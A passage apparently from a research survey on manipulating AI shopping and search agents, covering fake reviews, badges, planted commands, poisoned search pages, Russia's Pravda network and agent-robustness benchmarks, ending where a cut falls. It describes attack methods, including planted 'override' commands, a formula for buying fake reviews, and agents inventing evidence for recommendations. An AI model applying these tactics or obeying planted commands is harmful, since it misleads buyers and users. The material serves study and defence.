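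Nestaas and colleagues suggest that an assistant could instead show which claim led to each recommendation, so the user can judge it. They add that nobody can yet trace a model's decisions reliably, and that manipulators would also learn from such explanations which claims work best.

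## Fake reviews and badges aimed at shopping agents

Buyers tend to put more weight on star ratings, badges and reviews, which appear to come from someone else, than on a shop's claims about its own products. Shopping agents, AI systems that compare products for a user and sometimes buy one, also respond to these signals. An agent that only recommends products is a reading agent, and one that also buys them chooses from the same listings.

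### A mock shop with randomized listings

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to measure what influences an agent's choice of product. The shop's results page shows eight products in two rows of four, based on Amazon listings in categories such as toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot and a request to pick something that would suit a typical person.

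The team generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories. In each version, they shuffled the products and varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also attached three labels at random, so better products were no more likely to have one. The labels were "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's endorsement) and a notice that only a few items were left.

They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each feature adds to or subtracts from a product's score:

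chance of choosing a product = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) for all eight products

The table applies the study's estimates to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 9. For GPT-4.1, an extra 0.1 stars adds 0.83 to the product's score, which multiplies its odds by e^0.83, or about 2.3. The odds become 2.3 to 9, a chance of about 20%.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
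|---|---|---|---|
| From the bottom row to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| 0.1 more stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| 10% lower price | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the top row instead of the bottom, so a seller who adapts to one version may lose the benefit with the next.

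Ratings strongly affected the agents' choices. With an extra 0.1 stars, a seller could charge 67% more without losing sales when the shopper was GPT-4.1, about a third more when it was Claude, and about a quarter more when it was Gemini. But when one item had 0.1 more stars than seven otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 still chose a lower-rated one 28.7% of the time.

In a separate test, an AI working for one seller was told to rewrite the seller's product description without inventing features. The AI could see the competing listings and how often the shopping agent chose each product. The rewrite raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the combinations of category and model showed no significant change, but a phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini. CORE's fake reviews had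 far larger effects, but they were revised repeatedly against the model's own rankings, while this description was revised only once.

The mock shop had no product pages. The agents saw each product's review count and average rating, but not the reviews themselves. The models also date from 2025, and the differences between them suggest that the exact figures will not carry over to current models.

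### Which signals a seller can fake

A seller writes the product description and can buy ratings and reviews. The marketplace awards the "Overall Pick" badge, so a seller cannot add it to a listing directly. But if the marketplace bases the award partly on ratings, a seller could earn the badge with fake reviews. A seller can display any badge on its own website.

A seller can often buy a better position through advertising. The "Sponsored" label lowers a product's chance of being chosen, but the better position may raise it by more. By the study's estimates, a product with a 10% chance in the bottom row that moves to the top row as an advertisement would reach about 25% with Claude and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only 11% with Gemini.

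*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) values such signals, or cues, more directly. It varies the price of a product that carries the cue to find the price at which the agent is equally likely to choose the product with or without the cue. The price difference at that point is what the cue is worth to the seller. The paper also cites ABxLab, an earlier test of several agents in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and persuasive text caused large and predictable shifts in the agents' choices.

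### False credentials in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), published by Microsoft researchers in October, describes a simulated market where AI agents act for both customers and businesses. Each customer's agent received a request, such as a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one. A purchase satisfied the customer only if it met every requirement. In one version of the market, businesses sold Mexican food, and in the other, contractors sold their services.

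To test manipulation, the team added one of these to a business's description:

- **False credentials:** a Michelin Guide listing and a nomination for a James Beard cooking award
- **Invented social proof:** 50,000 satisfied customers and a made-up quotation from one of them
- **Fear of rivals:** reports of contamination at nearby restaurants
- **A basic command:** an order to choose this restaurant regardless of other factors
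- **An emergency command:** an "override" telling agents to avoid named rivals because of a disease outbreak or criminal investigation

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the emergency command in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Commands often led them to send all their payments to the manipulative business. False credentials and social proof also increased their payments to it, especially those from the two small models. Qwen3-14B gave the manipulators little money, but it rarely managed to pay anyone, so this doesn't show that it resisted manipulation.

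The stronger models' results are encouraging, but two features of the test made the manipulation easier to resist. The planted text was blatant, with much of it in capital letters. The agents were also told to find the cheapest business that met a list of requirements, so a Michelin listing should not have affected their choice. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, where the user had no particular requirements, a badge at least doubled a product's chances of being chosen with every model. False credentials can more easily sway an agent asked to find "a good restaurant" than one given the dish, the seating and the price.

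A business in this market could gain more by answering quickly than by lying. The agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for being first. By contrast, GPT-4.1 chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in the search results, although it had strongly preferred the first product in the mock shop's plain list. This may be because the agents in the market could question the businesses before choosing.

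### Fake products, reviews and sales talk

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested whether AI systems with web search would recommend products that did not exist. They saved the pages that searches returned for 225 real products in 15 categories, then edited some of them to turn a real product into a fake one. Their test, called FORGE, is unrelated to the FORGE attack on research agents.

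All 12 models recommended fake products at least sometimes. Editing a single page fooled them in up to 27% of tests, and editing all of the top three pages raised this to 73.8%. The models were more vulnerable in categories where they had little reliable knowledge of the real products. Reasoning about the choice first did not protect them. To justify their recommendations, they often made up evidence of a product's popularity that was not even on the edited pages.

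These rates are much higher than for ordinary promotion in the Peking University sandbox, where three planted pages had almost no effect on the agents' top pick. One likely reason is that Luo and Chen's fake products took over pages that already ranked highly, along with what those pages said about the real products, while a seller's new page would have neither the ranking nor the existing text.

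Other experiments plant persuasive text in a shop. In one example from *AgentLAB* (2026), search results and product pages included claims that premium shirts last three times as long and that athletes choose them. The agent bought a $49.99 shirt, although it had seen one for $13.71. Without the planted text, the agents chose items close to the cheapest available. The attacks moved them towards items two to three times as expensive under the same instructions.

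*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) uses 200 shopping cases to test whether biased text can make a model recommend an inferior option written by an AI. The models tested included GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and the paper describes their recommendations as "easily hacked".

*Voluntary Servitude* (2026) describes the attack closest to the ordinary fake-review trade. The attacker finds the review sites, forums and listing pages that agents consult for a type of service, then posts invented reviews there. Each review is structured like an ordinary recommendation, and the attacker relies on the agent's own reasoning to turn it into a choice. An application is exposed if it reads from sites where anyone can post, treats that material as evidence, and recommends or acts on the model's selection. Most shopping assistants that search the web would meet all three conditions.

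### How many fake reviews it takes

Suppose an office lamp averages 4.2 stars and its rival averages 4.5. The lamp's seller can buy five-star reviews, and the number needed to reach a target average is:

invented reviews = genuine reviews × (target − current average) ÷ (5 − target)

| Genuine reviews | Invented reviews to reach 4.3 | Invented reviews to pass 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 13 |
| 200 | 29 | 121 |
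| 2,000 | 286 | 1,201 |

New products are therefore the cheapest to promote this way. A small improvement may also be enough to change an agent's choices. If the lamp has 200 genuine reviews, adding 29 invented ones raises both its average rating and its number of reviews, though its rating is still lower than its rival's. Allouah and colleagues' estimates imply that an agent that had chosen the lamp 10% of the time would now choose it about 16% of the time with Claude, 17% with Gemini and 22% with GPT-4.1.

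Many shops and agents also summarize the reviews. Suppose 60 of the 200 genuine reviewers liked the lamp's brightness and 30 complained that it flickered. A summary might read, "Customers like the brightness, but some report flickering." The seller then buys 121 reviews praising the lamp's steady light. This praise outnumbers the complaints about flickering by four to one, so the summary might become, "Most customers praise the steady, bright light, though a few mention flickering."

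The new summary describes the reviews accurately but misleads buyers about the lamp. If the program reads only the 50 newest reviews, and all of them are fake, the summary leaves out the flickering. The numbers would be different if the shop gave more weight to recent reviews or confirmed purchases.

### The law in the United States and Britain

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a rule against fake reviews in August 2024, and it took effect that October. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists the six practices it bans:

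- writing, buying, selling or publishing reviews by people who do not exist, have not used the product or misrepresent their experience
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- posting reviews by company insiders without saying who they are
- running a supposedly independent review site that covers the company's own products
- suppressing negative reviews through intimidation, or by passing off a selection as the full set
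- buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as followers and likes

The rule also covers AI-written reviews and star ratings without text, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each of the lamp's 121 invented reviews as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $6.4 million.

Enforcement began slowly. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) reports that the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies in December 2025. In April 2026, the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that TruHeight's employees wrote several thousand five-star customer reviews on its website and that the company used bots to post comments on its social media pages. In May, the US government and the state of Illinois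 sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it advertised fictitious local repair businesses and gave them fake five-star reviews.

The largest recent settlement also involves reviews. Shein, a clothing retailer based in Singapore, agreed in November to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allegations that it misled customers about delivery times, the origin of its cotton and the authenticity of its reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The order bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews. Shein did not admit liability and disputes parts of the FTC's account. Because the allegations went well beyond reviews, the sum is a poor guide to the penalty for fake reviews alone.

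In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has made it automatically illegal since April 2025 to post fake reviews or hide that someone paid for a review. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover. The CMA sent 54 advisory letters in July 2025 and opened its first five formal review cases under the Act in March 2026, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*.

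Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, describes two of the CMA's five investigations. The CMA is examining whether the delivery company Just Eat's rating system inflated some restaurants' scores, and whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews. In October, Cochrane (2026) wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* that all five were continuing. The CMA has not concluded that any of the companies broke the law.

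### Whether the law covers text written for machines

An invented customer review on a public page would probably break both laws even if its author expected only AI agents to read it. The American rule depends on whether the reviewer exists and had the experience described, and the British ban also concerns the review itself. People can also read the page, and a buyer who relies on an agent's recommendation is still misled.

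Regulators have already dealt with copies of misleading ratings. In an earlier case against the review platform Sitejabber, the FTC noted that the platform's inflated ratings also appeared in Google and other search results. In Britain, a company that confirms that a review is fake must remove it and update the star ratings, review counts and AI summaries based on it, according to RPC's *CMA launches 5 x investigations into fake and misleading review practices* (2026). This would correct the shop's summary for the lamp, but not a copy that an outside agent had already saved.

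The law is less clear about planted text that is not a review. A false Michelin listing in a restaurant's description falls outside the review rule, but general laws against misleading advertising should cover it. The planted guide to power stations might count as a company-controlled review site if its owner sold one of the products and claimed to be independent. A hidden command for an agent to pick a product is harder to classify, because it contains no claim about the product and is not aimed at a human buyer. None of the enforcement cases described here concerned text aimed at an agent.

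The company that provides the agent also has duties under consumer law. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain in November, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applies to such products as it does to any other. Companies must treat customers fairly and give them clear information that does not mislead. The statement does not specify what a provider must do about fake reviews that its agent reads.

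### How marketplaces screen reviews

British law requires companies that publish reviews to look for fakes instead of waiting for complaints. Their systems must at least detect suspicious reviews, investigate them and act on the results, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Amazon and Google have given the CMA formal undertakings to improve how they find and remove fake reviews. Trustpilot, a large review site, uses automated fraud detection. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) notes that AI recommendations have made the reliability of such sites more commercially important.

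Sellers of fake reviews adapt to the screening. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes black markets that operate openly, often through Facebook. Sellers recruit people to post five-star reviews on Amazon or Google Maps in return for free products or commissions. Specialized websites organize the same service using real people or bots.

Reviews written in exchange for free products are particularly hard to detect. The reviewer may be a real person who ordered and received the product through a real account, so the review could pass a check for confirmed purchases. The text may also look ordinary. The marketplace would have to find the payment or arrangement behind the review, which may have been made on another company's site.

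A shopping agent that reads only a marketplace's own reviews benefits from whatever screening the marketplace does. If it also searches forums, blogs and the seller's website, it may find praise that the marketplace would have removed.

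## The Pravda network and Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. The sites have so few readers that several research groups suspect the operators are publishing for AI systems instead. In 2025 and 2026, five teams measured how often chatbots repeat Russian false claims or cite Russian sources. Their headline figures range from 5% to about 70%, largely because the teams asked different kinds of questions and counted different things as failures.

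### Millions of articles and few readers

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Viginum says the sites are administered by TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, used to work for a firm that built websites for the Russian-backed Crimean government. Many of the sites have "pravda", the Russian word for "truth", in their addresses. Pravda.ru has a different owner and is not part of the network.

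Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) describe the network in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, written for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Their full report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, counts about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. About 70 target Europe, in languages including Czech and Irish, and about 40 are Russian-language sites named after places in Ukraine. Other counts are higher, partly because the operators keep adding domains. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, lists more than 190 sites, and Brandizzi compiled a list of 306 domains in *The Digital Poisoners*.

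The network copies and translates material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own stories. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that it publishes 3.6 million articles a year, based on an average of 20,273 every 48 hours. The sample left out some of the busiest sites, so the true figure may be higher.

Hardly anyone reads these articles. One of the main English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each. The American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that the operators wanted to fill language models' training data with their articles, and called this "LLM grooming".

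The evidence of the operators' intent is indirect. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a conference there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has carried Dougan's stories, but their report does not show that he runs it or speaks for its operators.

Other motives could explain a network with so few readers. *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that the operators launched many country sites in April 2024, before the European Parliament elections. The timing suggests that they also hoped to reach voters, perhaps through search engines. People who run Russian campaigns also often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and ten thousand articles a day would look impressive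 in a progress report even if few people read them.

Evidence of intent is clearer for a different Russian operator, the Social Design Agency, a contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked files from the agency, dated May 2023 to April 2026. According to Bloomberg, as quoted in beSpacific's *Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality*, the files describe plans to build websites that capture search traffic and influence chatbots.

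InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) describes the agency's project to publish Wikipedia-style sites with misleading material about Armenian politicians, including the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. The agency set up at least three such sites, which the hosting company later blocked. It also planned about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. The files show that some Russian operators target chatbots, but not that the Pravda network does or that the agency's plans worked.

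### Four audits of chatbot answers

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. They wrote three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither. For example, the researchers asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Six chatbots answered as if he had, although the app had never been available in Ukraine.

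Only 56 of the 450 answers (12.4%) linked to a false story on a Pravda site, though two of the chatbots never give sources. Because the network copies its stories, a chatbot could have picked up the same claims from RT or social media. The 33.6% therefore measures how often chatbots repeated claims the network had also published, not how much the network influenced them. NewsGuard also wrote that the network's 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated" in the outputs of Western AI systems, but the chatbots in its audit cited 92 of them.

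In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported much lower rates. On one day in April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Manchester and Bern, using four instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used it to support a false claim.

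The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, looked at a wider set of sources. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes its investigation of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, which used 300 prompts in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian on subjects such as NATO, peace talks and Ukrainian conscription. According to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*, nearly one in five answers cited Russian state-controlled outlets, including some banned in the EU.

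In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI). Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021 as a supposed human rights organization. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten R-FBI articles and wrote prompts about them in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

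The Demos team collected 3,000 answers from five models. Of these, 16.6% repeated a claim uncritically, endorsed it or treated R-FBI's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate, 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. Miller (2026), the study's lead author, says in the summary *AI Manipulation* that the answers cited the operation's material through 437 different links. The links led to several connected sites, which made one source look like many.

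| Study | Test | What counts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 chatbots, 15 false claims, 3 prompt styles | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 4 chatbots, 13 questions in English | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Same answers | Same test | Citing a Pravda site for any purpose | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 4 chatbots, 300 prompts in 5 languages | Citing a Russian state-linked source | About 18% |
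| Miller | 5 models, 50 claims in 3 languages | Repeating or legitimizing the claim | 16.6% |

### One set of answers, two rates

A chatbot can cite a propaganda site while rejecting a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues found 34 answers with a Pravda link, 30 of which did not support the false claim. Of those 30, ten described "conflicting reports", ten called the claim unverified, nine connected it with disinformation outlets or campaigns, and only one identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation. The failure rate is 8% if all 34 answers count as failures, and 1% if the 30 that did not support the claim are excluded.

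This choice also affects the comparison between models in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, a study the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) published in October 2026. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream news barely covers. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. The table converts GDI's percentages into approximate numbers of answers.

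| Treatment of the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat it | 38 | 37 |
| Repeated it and flagged or contradicted it | 54 | 18 |
| Repeated it without judging it | 11 | 29 |
| Presented it as true | 25 | 44 |
| **Failure rate if every repetition counts** | 70% | 71% |
| **Failure rate if only presenting it as true counts** | 20% | 34% |

The models do equally badly if every repetition of the claim counts as a failure, but Mistral's failure rate is well above Claude's if only presenting the claim as true counts. NewsGuard's rule would put Claude's rate between 28% and 70%, because it counts a repetition with only a caveat as misinformation but does not count a debunking. GDI's published figures combine repetitions that carry only a caveat with debunkings.

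One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude replied that Russia's defence ministry claimed to have taken the village, but that it could find no independent confirmation. NewsGuard's rule would probably class this reply as misinformation, despite the attribution and the caveat. Mistral answered the same question eight times, and its answers fell into all four categories in the table. In one answer it said there was no evidence that Russia had taken the village, and in another it stated the capture as fact.

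The share of answers that present a claim as true is the best measure of how often a chatbot directly misleads people. A count of every answer that repeats a claim includes many useful ones, especially about a war, where readers may want to know what each side says. Citations are worth counting separately because even an answer that debunks a claim can link readers to a propaganda site that carries no warning.

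### Leading questions and obscure claims

The wording of the questions affected the rates too. Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe* reports ISD's finding that chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in just over 10% of answers to neutral questions and roughly 25% of answers to malicious ones. NewsGuard used leading or malicious wording for two-thirds of its prompts, but did not publish separate results for each style or its full list of prompts. Its overall figure is therefore a poor estimate for neutral questions.

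Leading questions are still worth testing, because someone who has already seen a false story may well ask why Zelensky banned an app rather than whether he did. The malicious prompts test for a different problem, which is misuse of the chatbot. A user who asks for misinformation and gets it has not been misled by a planted source.

The choice of claim mattered just as much in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. The appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists the questions that led chatbots to cite the network:

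| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from the NewsGuard audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found in particular Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

All 34 citations appeared in answers to five of the 13 questions, and Copilot made 28 of them. On three questions, including one about alleged US biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, Copilot cited a Pravda site in all eight of its answers. The 8% average therefore combines a few questions on which Copilot reliably cited the network with eight on which no chatbot did.

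Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, so their results may not apply to languages with less independent reporting. The audits also used different versions of the models. Alyukov and colleagues typed their questions into the public websites, as an ordinary user would. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, which was available only to developers and has since been retired. Mistral said the study had tested its raw model rather than its finished assistant, which checks context before answering. These are fair objections to treating 16.6% as the rate for consumer chatbots, although companies also build products on developer models.

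Newer products may handle the best-known claims better. In November 2025, an author at the University of Technology Sydney put two of NewsGuard's questions to ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots labelled the claims false and linked to fact-checks (UTS, 2025). The author described this quick test as anecdotal, and by then the publicity around NewsGuard's report had given the chatbots more debunkings to find.

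### Data voids and deliberate grooming

Alyukov and colleagues argued that data voids explain the Pravda citations better than grooming does. The network's sites appeared mostly in answers to questions about details that reputable outlets had not covered. If the network had broadly influenced chatbots, they reasoned, its sites should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. Thomas Germain's hot-dog page succeeded in a similar data void on a trivial topic.

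The study gives good evidence that chatbots cite the network mainly on obscure subjects, though the team tested only 13 questions. It gives much weaker evidence about the operators' intentions, because a network that copies almost everything it finds would be cited mainly on subjects with little independent coverage, whether or not its operators had AI in mind.

Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because they would then expect it to concentrate on obscure subjects instead of translating pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. However, automated copying takes little effort, and an operator who publishes thousands of articles a day doesn't need to know in advance which ones will have little competition. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, argues that data voids and deliberate grooming both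 occur.

A propagandist can also create a data void by inventing an event. Newspapers do not normally report that an army has not captured a village, so a search for the capture may find only the false reports. The GDI results fit this explanation, since all its questions concerned data voids and its rates were high. However, GDI did not ask the same models about well-covered subjects, so its study cannot show how much of the rate was due to the data voids.

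Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search engines warn users about data voids and pass the warnings on to chatbots. They also suggest that search companies work with news organizations to fill the voids in advance. This could help with recurring stories, such as those about biological laboratories, but journalists can hardly debunk every invented event in advance.

### Live search and training data

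Most of the evidence for influence on chatbots concerns live search. In NewsGuard's audit, published on 6 March 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February. The model could hardly have learned about it in training within two weeks, so the chatbot must have found it in a search. Claude's answer about Volnoye likewise quoted Russian reports from 19 July 2026.

It is harder to tell where a claim came from when the answer has no links. In the tests by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, or 13.5% of its own answers, but it never cited a Pravda site. It may have relied on its training, read other sites or made something up. Citation counts can also miss sources that a model read. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI also had to look for sources in the text of the answers.

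The Demos study does not separate the two routes either. Miller attributes the results to live search, and the 437 links support this for the answers that contained them. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post about the study, objects that some of the claims could have come from the models' training data. It also challenges the evidence that R-FBI set up its pages for AI. Demos found that 98% of the pages it audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. According to the blog, a common WordPress plugin adds this setting automatically, and Demos's own page about the report has it too. The setting is therefore weak evidence that R-FBI planned to influence AI.

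The best evidence on whether Pravda pages enter training data comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), which searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The archive contained 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release, which has roughly two billion pages, they would make up about one page in 50,000.

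DFRLab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had memorized Russian propaganda. Given the opening sentence of a January 2023 RT article about alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The test shows that RT's text reached the model's training data, but not that a chatbot built on the model would call the story true, because completing a text is different from answering a question about it.

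Material in the archive does not always reach a model. Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of its text. Common Crawl had saved many pages from a Chinese network called Glassbridge without their articles, because the sites load the text with code that its crawler does not run.

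DFRLab could not run the memory test on the Pravda network because Llama's training data ended in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer. DFRLab still predicts that the network's pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. That is possible, particularly on subjects with little other coverage, but the pages would first have to get past the developers' filters and then change a model's answers. So far, there is evidence that the network influences answers through live search, but no proof that it does so through training.

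### Filters, sanctions and Wikipedia

To reduce the influence of planted pages, a developer can block their sites when a chatbot searches. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but the result fits a warning from Sadeghi and Blachez that blocking Pravda sites would leave the same claims available at their original sources.

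Developers can also filter training data. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training texts. They knew of no developers who had done this before.

The larger companies have described their precautions only in general terms. When Nilsson-Julien asked about the Demos findings, Mistral said it was investing in detecting and preventing disinformation. OpenAI said it had teams that disrupt covert influence operations, and a source familiar with Anthropic described similar work there. xAI and Google had not replied by publication.

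OpenAI has also banned ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to a Russia-linked campaign. The campaign ran a website with copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favored Russia. Closing the accounts makes it harder to produce such material with ChatGPT, but chatbots can still read sites that are already online.

The EU has banned the state outlets RT and Sputnik, and NewsGuard notes that it has also sanctioned R-FBI and Dougan. But in September 2026, nearly a year after the ISD study, Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were still serving content from sanctioned state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). The EU's counter-disinformation project, EUvsDisinfo, has warned about LLM grooming.

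A sanctions list gives developers names to block or label, but developers who rely on it can miss copies of the same material on unlisted sites. Banning every mention of a sanctioned outlet would go too far, since a chatbot may need to cite a Russian state outlet to report what the Kremlin said. GDI considers such citations acceptable if the answer names the source and gives enough context. Most of the answers in Demos's 30.9% group would not meet that standard because they did not mention the sanctions.

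DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found that Wikipedia contributors regularly cited Pravda sites as sources. A claim from RT could therefore appear in a Wikipedia article with a link to an unfamiliar news site, avoiding restrictions on links to RT itself. A chatbot that relies on Wikipedia could then repeat the claim without visiting a Pravda page, so blocking Pravda sites would not prevent this.

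## Tests of whether search agents notice planted evidence

A blocklist such as the one GDI tried on Claude protects an agent only from sites that somebody has already identified. On any other page, the agent itself has to notice that something is wrong. Several benchmarks now test this by giving many agents the same planted material, so that differences in the results come from the agents and not the attack.

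### One unreliable page among real results

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, misinformation and prompt injection. In each, the agent received an ordinary question and five real search results, plus one misleading page written by a language model. That page came last in the list and appeared only in the first search, so an agent that kept searching had a chance to discard it.

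The team tested 17 models in three scaffolds, the programs that control how a model searches and what it receives. The simplest searched once for the user's exact words. A tool-calling scaffold let the model make up to three searches of its own, and a deep research scaffold ran up to three rounds with two queries each.

The planted page succeeded most often against GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest scaffold, in 90.5% of runs. Against the same model, it succeeded in 77.8% of runs with tool calling and 57.4% with deep research. Its lowest success rate was 4.6%, against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling.

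Deep research seems to have helped GPT-4.1-mini mainly by making it search more. When the agents could use up to nine searches and decide when to stop, the simpler tool-calling agent failed in 74.3% of runs and the deep research agent in 57%. When the researchers forced both to use all nine, the tool-calling agent's failure rate fell to 36.7% and the deep research agent's to 46.2%. But every search after the first returned only genuine results, and an attacker with several pages could plant false results in later searches too.

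The high rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the planted page had already fooled Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Comparisons between agents are more reliable. They also examined ordinary searches with nothing planted and found that content farms and similar sites supplied 4.3% of 8,933 top-ranked results. Turning search on changed an agent's yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

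Misinformation was the most effective of the five risks, and prompt injection was among the least effective. GPT-5 with tool calling never followed a planted command, but other kinds of planted page did mislead it.

The team tried two defences. Reminding the agent in its prompt that some websites are unreliable did little. Filtering each result before the agent read it roughly halved the attack's success rate, although the filter caught only 44.2% of the planted pages. The filter ran on GPT-4.1-mini, the model that had done worst as an agent. This model could often recognize a planted page when that was its only task, but it used such pages when answering questions.

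### Three pages that agree

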